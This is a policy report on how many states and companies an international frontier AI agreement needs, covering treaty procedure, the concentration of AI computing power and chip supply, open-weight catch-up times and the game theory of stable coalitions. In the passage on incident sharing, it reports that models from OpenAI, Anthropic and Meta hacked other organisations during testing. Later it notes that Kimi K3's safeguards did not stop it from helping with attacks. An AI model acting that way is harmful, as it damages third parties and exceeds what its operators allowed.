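# How many must join an international frontier AI agreement, and how those outside affect it

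## Membership, non-membership and what it means for an agreement to hold

In an international agreement on frontier AI, governments, companies or both promise to handle the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time in a particular way, for instance by testing them before release or telling one another when something goes wrong. Who signs varies widely. On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and work towards an international body to oversee it. The signatories of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) include the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. The United States and China, the two states that lead in AI, did not sign.

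The usual case for international agreements suggests that such absences matter. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the treaty proposals made since 2023 and found researchers giving three reasons to prefer treaties to national rules: the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance takes cooperation; the harms cross borders; and states that compete with each other may neglect safety. All three are also reasons to worry about whoever stays outside. If an accident in one country can hurt people in another, the second country's own rules won't be enough to protect them.

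In this report, a developer is a company or state body that trains frontier AI systems. A signatory is a state or company that has signed or endorsed a text, whether or not the text is legally binding on it. A party is a state that is legally bound by a treaty. A non-signatory is any relevant state or company outside an agreement, for whatever reason.

### How a state joins, and how a company does

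Endorsement is the least demanding way to join an agreement. A leader adds their name to a political statement without a parliamentary vote, and no legal duty follows. The September call is one such statement. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that it is not binding, sets up no agency and fixes no technical thresholds. A government that breaks such a promise faces some embarrassment and may lose some goodwill.

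A treaty takes longer. The negotiating states first adopt the text. DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, defines adoption as the formal act that settles the text's form and content. The states then sign, but for most important treaties signature does not yet bind them. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that where a treaty requires ratification, a signature shows willingness to continue the process and entitles the state to ratify later. Signature does create one immediate duty, to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

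Ratification is the step by which a state consents to be bound, usually after some domestic procedure. Some states deposit an "acceptance" or "approval" instead, which WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, notes has the same legal effect. Accession also has this effect, and is how a state joins a treaty that others have already negotiated and signed. It isn't always available, because a treaty may be open to every state or only to "a limited and defined number", according to the UN's glossary, which the Canadian library federation FOPL reproduces.

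The last step is entry into force, after which the treaty binds the states that have consented to it. Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, in Trans-Lex's edition, makes every treaty in force binding "upon the parties to it", and Article 27 stops a party from using its domestic law as an excuse for not complying. Entry into force can take years. States concluded the Vienna Convention itself in May 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980, according to the United Nations' record.

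A company can do none of this, because treaties of this kind are between states. A treaty binds a developer only if a party turns it into national law and has some power over that developer. A company can sign a public commitment, but any legal force must come from elsewhere, such as a contract or a statute that punishes false statements.

Both states and companies signed the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), policy makers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six states and ten companies among the signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed but their home government did not, whereas Mistral and its home government, France, both did. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French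 presidency's communiqué gave neither a timetable nor a sanctions regime, so it may not matter much yet whether a company's home government signed, but it would if someone tried to turn the promises into law.

### Who is outside, and why

Outsiders differ, and a measure that would win over one may do nothing for another.

The simplest kind of non-member is the refuser, a state that could join but declines. The United States comes close to being one. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that two days before the September call, President Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. Even so, his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting in November, though he left without signing. China is harder to classify. It signed neither text, but Computer Weekly lists it as a signatory of the 2023 Bletchley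 Declaration, the first summit statement on AI safety, so refusing one text does not necessarily mean refusing all international cooperation on AI safety.

Some states are undecided. Britain did not sign the September call, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, joined the Paris meeting by video and offered the expertise of the British AI Security Institute. Romania was not on the September list at its launch, but its foreign minister attended the follow-up meeting on 28 October, which drew leaders from 31 countries according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026). Both texts remain open to new supporters. It can be hard to tell whether a state is undecided or politely refusing until a deadline forces it to choose.

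An uninvited state is outside the agreement because the members want to keep it out or because the drafters restricted accession. Offering benefits or threatening penalties to get it to join makes no sense, since the members could simply let it in.

A state may also sign an agreement and never ratify it. The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 and still hasn't ratified it, though the State Department regards many of its provisions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined. The United States is therefore also an example of an outsider that complies anyway. Companies can comply from outside too. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review of proposed AI bodies, describes how one jurisdiction's rules can spill over into others, as in the "Brussels Effect", where firms elsewhere adopt European Union rules to sell in Europe. Such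 outsiders are useful to the members, but they have promised them nothing, owe them no inspections and can stop complying when they like.

### What it means for an agreement to hold

Saying that an agreement will "hold" can mean that it will take effect, that its members will keep to it, or that it will achieve its purpose. These can require quite different numbers of members.

Suppose a treaty forbids anyone to train an AI system above a certain size until independent testers have approved the plan, and enters into force once ten states have ratified it. Lawyers and economists call this ratification threshold a minimum participation clause. State A has 60 per cent of the world's frontier computing power, B has 25 per cent and C has 10 per cent. The other 5 per cent is spread too thinly among everyone else for any of them to train a system that large.

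If ten of the smaller states ratify, the treaty takes effect and all ten comply easily, but it changes nothing because none of them was going to build the forbidden systems anyway. If A and B also ratify, each will wait for the testers only as long as the other does, so compliance depends on those two and the ten have little influence over it. C, still outside the treaty, can go on training, perhaps a year or two behind where A would have been. If the purpose is to ensure that nobody trains such a system untested, the treaty needs A, B and C.

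The treaty therefore needs ten states to take effect, but only two to last and three to work. If only A, B and C had ratified, the treaty would have been seven ratifications short of entering into force, even though those three were the only states whose behaviour needed to change.

### Breadth, depth, coverage, free riding and leakage

Breadth is the number and variety of an agreement's members. The Bletchley Declaration was broad, with 28 governments and the European Union. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) came from a summit six months later and was much narrower, with ten states and the European Union but not China.

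Depth is how far an agreement makes members do what they would not have done anyway. It is easy to overestimate, because a strictly worded agreement may not require its members to change what they do. The invented treaty is deep for A, which has to hold back systems it could already be training, but shallow for the ten small states, which would have followed its strict rule anyway.

Coverage is the share of the relevant activity that falls under an agreement and that its members can verify. With only the ten small states, the invented treaty covers less than 5 per cent of frontier computing power. Adding A and B raises that to between 85 and 90 per cent, provided inspectors can get into the data centres.

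Computing power is the usual measure here. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers value it because it is a physical resource that outsiders can detect and measure, and because its supply chain is concentrated. Most of the proposals they reviewed regulate any model whose training takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations, with proposed limits ranging from 10^21 to 10^25. A treaty with a limit at the low end would cover far smaller training runs, and therefore probably many more developers in more countries, so the choice of limit helps determine whose absence matters.

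The threshold also has to change, because developers need less computing power to reach a given capability as algorithms improve. The proposals therefore provide for regular revision. One would have the parties meet at least once a year, and some researchers want a review every couple of months. Each time the threshold falls, more states may need to join. Critics add that the link between computing power and capability is only an observed pattern, so any coverage figure based on it is rough.

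Free riding is benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the burden. Leakage is the movement or growth of restricted activity outside an agreement because members restrain themselves. The two often occur together, but they are different problems. C is free riding if it carries on exactly as it would have without the treaty while its citizens enjoy the greater safety that A and B's restraint provides. Leakage occurs if investors then move their money from A to C, A's engineers follow, and C trains larger systems than it otherwise would have. Leakage is worse for the members because their own restraint has increased the activity they wanted to limit.

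### Why the number of signatures is a poor guide

Even counts of who joined are unreliable. For the September call, The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* gave 20 countries and the European Union, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) gave 21 countries and the European Commission, and InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) gave 22 countries. The list at launch has 22 names, but two are Finnish and one is the Commission's president, so the right figure for that day is 20 states. For the Paris Call, Stanciuc gave ten companies and Libnanews gave seven.

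Even an accurate count of signatories gives every signature equal weight, but a signature's value depends on what the agreement is for. Maas and Villalobos sort proposed AI institutions into seven types by function, from building scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions. Sharing incident reports, setting test standards and limiting development illustrate how much the required membership can vary.

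Sharing reports of safety incidents works with very few members. Two states can start, and if another stays out, they lose little more than its reports, though these may include some of the ones they most want. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed cases in which their models hacked other organisations during testing. All three are American, so a scheme without the United States would depend on such companies reporting incidents voluntarily, or on their victims reporting them. The Seoul group, which included the United States, planned to share information about models and monitor incidents, according to the UK government.

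Common test standards require somewhat more. Members need the skill to test frontier models, and a market large enough that developers elsewhere find it worth passing the tests. A small group may well be the better place to begin. Maas and Villalobos observe that informal clubs such as the G7 can often settle policy faster because their members already roughly agree. The risk is that states outside the group adopt a rival standard. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. If those approaches differ widely, a developer can choose the easiest.

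Non-members can undermine limits on development far more easily, because even one state that can train a frontier system may undo the whole effort by staying out. The damage depends on how far that state is behind the members and whether it can still get the chips it needs. A state with no prospect of training such a system adds almost nothing to coverage by joining, though it may help in other ways, such as by refusing to host data centres for those who want to escape the rules.

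## How many states and companies control frontier AI

Few states could undo a limit on frontier development by staying outside it, because few have a developer near the frontier. By most counts, only the United States and China do. Together they have about eleven important companies, and a handful of other states supply what those companies need to get their chips.

Most of the numbers come from one research organisation, Epoch AI, which collects data on AI models and the chips they use. Think tanks, newsletters and government economists often quote its estimates, so several sources that agree on a figure may all be repeating Epoch's.

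### Which developers are near the frontier

The five developers with the most computing power at the end of 2025 were probably OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). All five are American. Epoch chose them for their resources, not the quality of their models, and says it knows little about what Microsoft and Amazon do in-house, so one or two more companies could belong on the list.

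China's leading developers are a mix of large technology companies and startups. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Zhipu. Moonshot AI belongs with them. Its Kimi K3 scored higher on hacking tests than any earlier open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

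How many of the five American and six Chinese companies an agreement must cover depends on what it restricts. 80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones. A rule about systems more capable than any that exist would therefore at first constrain mainly the American companies, but all eleven would have to be bound from the start if the rule covered capabilities that the leaders reached a year ago.

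Mistral could arguably be added, which would bring in France. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, says Mistral has achieved results comparable to those of leading models at lower cost. But the computing power behind its models is comparatively small. The commentator Dror Poleg added up the estimated training computation of the models in an Epoch database and found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of that total as of August 2026.

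### Where the computing power is

Analysts measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform the same number of operations per second. Several methods exist for estimating each country's total, and their results differ slightly.

One way to estimate how many states control frontier AI is to track where AI chips end up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and estimates of domestic production, and finds that 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that cites Epoch's yearly figures, puts it at 60 to 63 per cent for 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent for 2025 and 78 per cent for the first half of 2026.

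Customs records are weak evidence of smuggling because smugglers don't report honestly. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Another way is to list the large chip clusters that researchers can find. Epoch AI did this for May 2025 and found about three-quarters of the computing power in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figure as a lower bound because so little is known about China's data centres. However, 80,000 Hours puts US computing power at roughly 16 times China's, which would give China at most 6 per cent of the world total.

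Smuggling accounts for part of the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimated it in two ways, from allegations of chips leaving legal supply chains and from the trade in smuggled chips inside China, and the results overlapped substantially. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, about a third of China's total. That implies China had some 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide by then, which fits the customs estimate. But the smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the figure for China's legal stock is right, that range puts China's share of the world total between 8 and 15 per cent.

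A complete record of where the chips are would not show who uses them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the source of the cluster estimates, notes that customers can use many of these systems remotely through cloud services. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rent abroad about a fifth of their computing power, and about a third of the computing power they could use to train the most advanced models. Three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor hold roughly 94 per cent of the overseas capacity that Epoch has linked to Chinese tenants. An agreement between only the United States and China would not give inspectors the right to enter those sites.

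The United States may shrink that pool. On 16 November 2026 it issued a rule requiring a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. ChinaTalk doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

### Who owns it and who uses it

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. This share is distinct from the 72 per cent of computing power located in the United States, because American companies have data centres abroad and other owners have chips in America.

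Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates ownership by dividing chip makers' sales among buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It runs the calculation many times with different assumptions and reports the median. It leaves smuggled chips out of the Chinese total, and it assigns a significant minority of chips to "other" owners, a group it can't break down further.

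OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear among the owners of computing power because they rent nearly all of what they use. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10 to 15 per cent of what was running worldwide. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had about 20 to 30 per cent. The Google and Meta labs had perhaps another 15 per cent, based on a guess that each lab uses about half of its parent company's chips.

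The biggest unknown is how many of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then were in operation. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were, and if it takes six, about 12 million were. Either way, the five leading developers probably used less than half.

It therefore matters a good deal which companies sign a commitment. A promise by the five leading developers would cover less than half of the world's AI computing power, while one by the five largest owners of that power could cover 71 per cent, including much of what OpenAI and Anthropic rent. The rest is used for other work, such as choosing what people see on Instagram, and a limit on frontier training might safely ignore it as long as those chips were not switched to frontier training.

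The developers' share of computing power may also rise without anyone new signing. In an example from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world total and quadruple their computing power each year while the total triples. They would have 40 per cent after two and a half years.

### Who makes the chips

The chip supply is even more concentrated. Chips designed by Nvidia, an American company, provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip.

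An AI processor needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it, and two of the companies that make them, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean. Even China's flagship chip has depended on Taiwan and South Korea. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found processor dies from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from the Korean firms.

The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. Heffernan notes in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that ASML doesn't ship these machines to China but still sells some older models there. Japanese companies make other machines and materials for chip factories. Each country's role is hard to express as a share of computing power, because a factory needs all of its essential machines to produce anything.

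Control of production matters because an agreement that registered every existing chip but missed new ones would soon cover only a small part of the total. According to Stanford HAI, world capacity is growing 3.3 times a year. At that rate, today's chips will make up about 30 per cent of the total in a year and 9 per cent in two. Growth may be a little slower, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the rise in the computing power of newly sold chips at about 2.5 times a year, but today's chips would still soon be a small part of the total.

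New factories are unlikely to reduce this concentration quickly. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes chip production as the binding constraint on the growth of AI computing power, because manufacturing capacity takes years to add.

### What different groups of members would cover

The table compares four possible memberships. Middle powers are states with economic or diplomatic weight but no leading frontier developer. The customs estimates cover chips supplied since 2022, and the cluster estimates date from May 2025. An asterisk marks a count, sum or remainder calculated from the published figures. An empty cell marks a share that the estimates do not include.

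| Members | Developers at or near the frontier, of 11* | AI computing power, from customs records | AI computing power, from known clusters | Manufacture of leading AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 5* | 72% | about 75% | |
| United States and China | 11* | about 82%* | about 90%* | |
| Those two with Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan | 11* | at least 82%* | at least 90%* | almost all |
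| Middle powers without the United States or China | 0* | at most 18%* | at most 10%* | almost all, if Taiwan joins |

These are ceilings, because inspectors would have to find the smuggled chips as well as the registered ones.

China's membership matters more than its share of computing power suggests. Adding China raises the share of computing power an agreement covers by only 10 to 15 percentage points, but it more than doubles the number of developers covered. Chinese developers stay within about half a year of the leaders with a fraction of the chips.

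Chip suppliers would add no leading developer to the group and an unknown but probably modest amount of computing power, but their membership would let the group see almost every advanced chip as it leaves the factory. If they stayed outside, they could use their position in the supply chain as leverage.

If the middle powers' 18 per cent share is applied to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, it comes to 3.6 million, about twice what OpenAI was using. But this computing power is spread across dozens of countries and owners. The essay on mid-sized economies argues that they should pool it, and notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But the infrastructure it lists is modest. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 processors, and the five "gigafactories" that the European Union plans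 for 2027 would have a little over 100,000 chips each. Unless they get much better chips than the H100, all five together would have less than a third of the H100-equivalents that OpenAI had in 2025.

### How China's own chips affect coverage

An agreement that relied on the supplier states to count chips would miss those that China makes entirely at home, because they never pass through a foreign factory or customs post.

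Few states and companies control frontier AI for now. Epoch expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are much weaker, its output would equal 880,000 H100s against Nvidia's 23 million, which is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's total, or 6 per cent at the extreme of Epoch's range. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, also gives 4 per cent for 2026, even with a deliberately higher assumption of 2 million Huawei chips, and forecasts 2 per cent for 2027.

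Memory is the main limit on Huawei's chip output. Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory, and with only Chinese-made memory its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China supplied in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

A small share of a very large total can still be enough to train a dangerous system. Huawei's chip output for 2026 alone equals about half the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. This is mainly a problem for agreements that leave China out, because if China joins and admits inspectors, the agreement covers its chips wherever they come from. The combined share of the United States and China also looks unlikely to change much. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will have around 15 per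 cent of the world's AI computing power, Europe 5 per cent and the rest of the world outside the United States 11 per cent. That would leave the United States and China with 84 per cent.

### How long before anyone can download it

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, no government can recall the copies. Rules can therefore restrict who uses a dangerous capability only until an open-weight model has the same capability.

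Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models take about four months to catch up with the best closed ones. On its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, the open-weight models had trailed by an average of 8 points since January, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In July, the British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* looked at hacking skills separately. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

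Both estimates may be too short. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the gap is almost twice as long as public tests suggest, which would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight. In tests by AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at hacking but remained well behind the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

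Members probably have four to eight months after the release of a closed model with a dangerous skill before anyone can download a similar one. According to 80,000 Hours, most Chinese developers publish their best models, so the length of that period depends heavily on them, and their government has signed neither of this autumn's texts.

It is less clear how quickly others would catch up if the leaders stopped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused, without enforcement elsewhere, the next-closest developer might take a couple of years. But followers may advance quickly partly because they can draw on the leaders' work. ChinaTalk lists training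 on a stronger model's answers, possibly stealing its weights, and the advantages of moving second as reasons why China lags less in capability than in computing power. To the extent that this is true, a pause by the leaders would slow the followers too, and the six-month estimate is too pessimistic.

### What better algorithms do to a fixed threshold

The effect of algorithmic progress on an agreement is easiest to see with a fixed limit on training compute. Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the limit.

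Each time better methods halve the computing power needed for a given capability, this has the same effect as doubling the limit. After one halving, developers could train R1's equivalent with 2 × 10^24 operations, which would still be forbidden. After two, they would need 10^24, which would be legal with approval. After nearly nine, they would need only 10^22, which would be legal without approval.

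How soon this happens depends on the rate, which is hard to establish because many developers no longer publish how much computation they use. If the computation required halves every six months, the ban on R1's equivalent lasts one year and the approval rule a little over four. If it halves every year, the ban lasts two years and the approval rule between eight and nine. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Having 90 times fewer parameters does not mean needing 90 times less training, and the comparison covers only several tests, but the result suggests that planning for slow progress would be unwise.

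The drafters can lower the limit to keep up, or restrict research into better algorithms, as Scher and colleagues also propose. If they lower it, states with quite modest hardware will soon be able to exceed it. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, so a thousand of them would take about a month to complete a run of 10^24 operations. Germany's Jupiter, with 24,000 similar processors, could finish it in little more than a day. If the limit then falls to 5 × 10^23 to match one halving, five hundred H100s could exceed it in about a month.

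## What economic theory says about stable numbers of members

A state whose restraint matters greatly to an AI agreement may still be better off outside it. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1990s, mostly in relation to pollution. No court or police force can make a sovereign state join a treaty or stay in one, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, which means that no member can gain by leaving and no outsider can gain by joining.

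In the basic models, self-enforcing treaties usually have between two and four members, however many states share the problem. Larger treaties tend to hold only when cooperation brings little benefit. Much of the later work is about how to enlarge them, usually by paying outsiders to join or penalising those who don't.

### Why stable treaties are small

A treaty is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. Economists first applied these tests to price-fixing cartels, according to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026). The tests treat the members as a single player that acts in the group's interest, while each outsider acts in its own.

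Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two models. One determines the membership, the terms and the outsiders' behaviour together, and in the other, countries repeat the same game forever. In both, treaties achieved little when many countries shared the resource. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, found that stable coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries.

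FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, published a worked example of Barrett's first model. Ten identical countries each decide how much pollution to cut. Each unit of pollution cut benefits all ten equally, but a country's cost rises with the square of the amount it cuts. If each country acts alone, each gets a payoff of 3,800. If all ten cooperate, each cuts ten times as much and gets 20,000.

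Yet only three countries will cooperate. If two join, they earn 4,000 each, while the outsiders earn 4,600 because they enjoy the cleaner environment and contribute less to it. A third country would also earn 4,600 as a member, so it loses nothing by joining and, by assumption, it does. A fourth would earn 5,600 as a member and 6,200 as an outsider, so it stays out. The three-member treaty achieves about 12 per cent of the gain from full cooperation.

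Adding more countries to the model doesn't make a larger group stable. Country i's payoff is wQ − cqᵢ²/2, where Q is the total cut, qᵢ is its own cut, and w and c set the benefit and the cost. A member of a group of s countries cuts s times as much as it would alone, at s² times the cost. It stays only if its payoff inside is at least what it would get by leaving, which requires s² − 4s + 3 ≤ 0. This is true only for groups of one to three, whatever the values of w and c and however many countries there are in the world.

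In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) calls this the "small coalition paradox". He breaks ties the other way, so his ten identical countries form five pairs, and the average carbon price is a fifth of what would be best for the world.

Other assumptions about costs and benefits can give different numbers of members, from none to every country. But FAO reports that when many countries share a problem, most of them sign only if full cooperation would hardly improve on no cooperation. One country's departure does so little harm to a large group that the rest have no reason to change their behaviour much, so the country that leaves faces little penalty.

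### Ten states

A simpler example leaves out how much each state does. Suppose ten equal states each choose whether to hold back from a risky activity, such as training AI systems above a certain size. Each state that holds back loses 3.5 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1.

Suppose there are ten states, and each one that holds back loses 3.5 but provides a benefit of 1 to every state, including itself. No state will hold back alone, because it would lose 3.5 and gain only 1. Three states won't do it together, because each would still gain only 3. Four states will, because each gains 4, for a net gain of 0.5. Each of the six outsiders also gains 4 but loses nothing.

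This membership of four passes both tests. If a member leaves, the other three no longer find restraint worthwhile, so they abandon it and the leaver gets 0 instead of 0.5. If an outsider joins, its payoff falls from 4 to 1.5. If all ten joined, each would get 6.5, which is more than anyone gets now, but any one of them could then get 9 by leaving.

Changing the cost of restraint shows why stable treaties are small when cooperation would gain most.

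| Cost of restraint to a state | Stable membership | Total gain of all ten states | Total gain if all ten joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 27 | 45 |
| 7.5 | 8 | 20 | 25 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

When restraint requires little sacrifice, two of the ten states can benefit from holding back on their own, and the other eight can free ride on them. When it requires a great deal, no state holds back unless all ten do, so none can free ride. But the states then gain little from cooperating, so a treaty with all ten members may be a sign that the problem was barely worth a treaty.

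### Paying states to join, or threatening to give up

Carraro and Siniscalco propose that members pay others to join. In the ten-state example, a fifth member would make the first four better off by a combined 4, but would itself be 2.5 worse off than if it stayed out. The four could pay it 2.5 to join and still have 0.875 each instead of 0.5.

Each of the four now has a reason to leave. A departing member would get 4, because four others would still be restraining themselves. The paper therefore concludes that payments need some form of commitment. If the original four could commit to staying, they could pay all six outsiders enough to join and still get 2.75 each.

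Nordhaus is wary of payments for another reason, which he calls the "stab-in-the-back syndrome". Three regions might agree to divide a gain of 300 equally, but two of them could then propose 110 each for themselves and 80 for the third. Some majority can always do better with a different division. He therefore leaves payments out of his own proposal, apart from suggesting that the poorest countries might be excused from the usual obligations.

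A more optimistic school assumes that one departure would bring down the whole treaty. All ten states then stay, because a state that left would get 0 instead of 6.5. *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs* (Tulkens, 1997) contrasts this "grand stable coalition" view with the "small stable coalitions" of Barrett, Carraro and Siniscalco. But if one state left, the other nine could carry on and get 5.5 each, so a state thinking of leaving might well doubt that they would give that up to punish it.

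Grabisch and colleagues describe a position in between, in which states look ahead to how others will react. In the example, a treaty of eight could then hold, as well as one of four. If one of the eight left, others would follow until only four remained, so the first to leave would end up with 4 instead of the 4.5 it had as a member. A treaty of nine or ten still wouldn't hold, because a state that left could count on eight others to stay.

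So the numbers are small partly because the model assumes that states are short-sighted. Governments can think more than one move ahead, but they would also need to predict correctly where the departures would stop.

### Tipping points and minimum participation clauses

Now suppose that each outsider loses 0.5 for every member that restrains itself, and that this loss doesn't reduce the members' own payoffs. The loss could come from a tariff, or from missing out on something the members share with each other. When m members restrain themselves, each outsider now gets 0.5m instead of m.

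| Other states already in | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

An agreement with four members is still stable, because a fifth state would lose by joining. An agreement with ten is now stable too, because a state's payoff would fall from 6.5 to 4.5 if it left. The difficulty is getting from four members to six, past the tipping point. Once five states are in, a sixth does equally well by joining or staying out (we assume, as FAO does, that an indifferent state joins), and any state after that does better by joining.

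A minimum participation clause of six deals with this. States can safely ratify early because the duty to hold back begins only once six have ratified. The sixth state then gets 2.5 if it ratifies and 0 if it doesn't, so the tie in the table disappears. The seventh through tenth states also gain by joining.

The clause has much less effect without the penalty. It would raise the stable membership only from four to six, because a seventh state would get 3.5 by joining and 6 by staying out. The drafters could instead require all ten states to ratify, which would give each state a choice between 6.5 and nothing. But any one state could then block the treaty, perhaps in the hope that the other nine would drop the clause and go ahead without it.

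The result depends on many assumptions:

- The ten states are equal, and every state knows the costs and benefits.
- Restraint is all or nothing, and everyone can see who is restraining themselves.
- Members act as a group and apply the penalty, which costs them nothing and provokes no retaliation.
- Each state cares only about its own payoff and expects enough others to ratify.

Relaxing just one of these assumptions can move the tipping point. If penalising each outsider reduced every member's payoff by 0.5, joining would not be worthwhile until seven others had joined, so the clause would have to require eight members. Members would also be tempted to stop applying the penalty. If there were six, each would get 0.5 with the penalty and 2.5 without it.

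### Clubs

An agreement that gives its members a benefit and can deny it to outsiders is a club. Nordhaus says a successful club needs something worth sharing, terms that leave every member better off, a way to exclude or penalise outsiders with little loss to members, and members who want to stay. Many treaties on global problems lack such a way to exclude outsiders, because a state can't easily keep the benefits of its own restraint from reaching other countries.

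Nordhaus proposes a trade penalty for countries that stay out of a climate agreement. Members would keep their domestic carbon price above an agreed minimum and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals also restricted trade with outsiders, but only in the goods it covered. Nordhaus prefers a tariff on all goods because its main purpose is to make countries join.

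He tested the idea with a model that divides the world into 15 regions and includes estimates of each region's emissions, the cost of cutting them, the damage from climate change and the effects of tariffs. He combined four carbon prices with eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10 per cent, and used a computer to search for sets of members that no group of regions would want to change.

With no tariff, no region joined. At the two lowest carbon prices, $12.50 and $25 a ton, tariffs of 2 or 3 per cent were enough for full participation. At $50, a tariff of 5 per cent or more achieved over 90 per cent of the possible gains. But at $100 some regions stayed out even with a 10 per cent tariff.

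At a carbon price of $25 a ton, with all other high-income countries in the club, joining would cost the United States $8.2 billion a year without a tariff but bring it $44.1 billion with a 4 per cent tariff. Much of the difference comes from the tariffs it could charge countries still outside, so that part of the incentive shrinks as they join.

Stricter rules weaken the club because they make membership more expensive without making the tariff more costly for non-members. At medium tariff rates, a target carbon price of $100 produced a lower average carbon price than a target of $50. So many regions stayed out that the penalty for staying out also became small.

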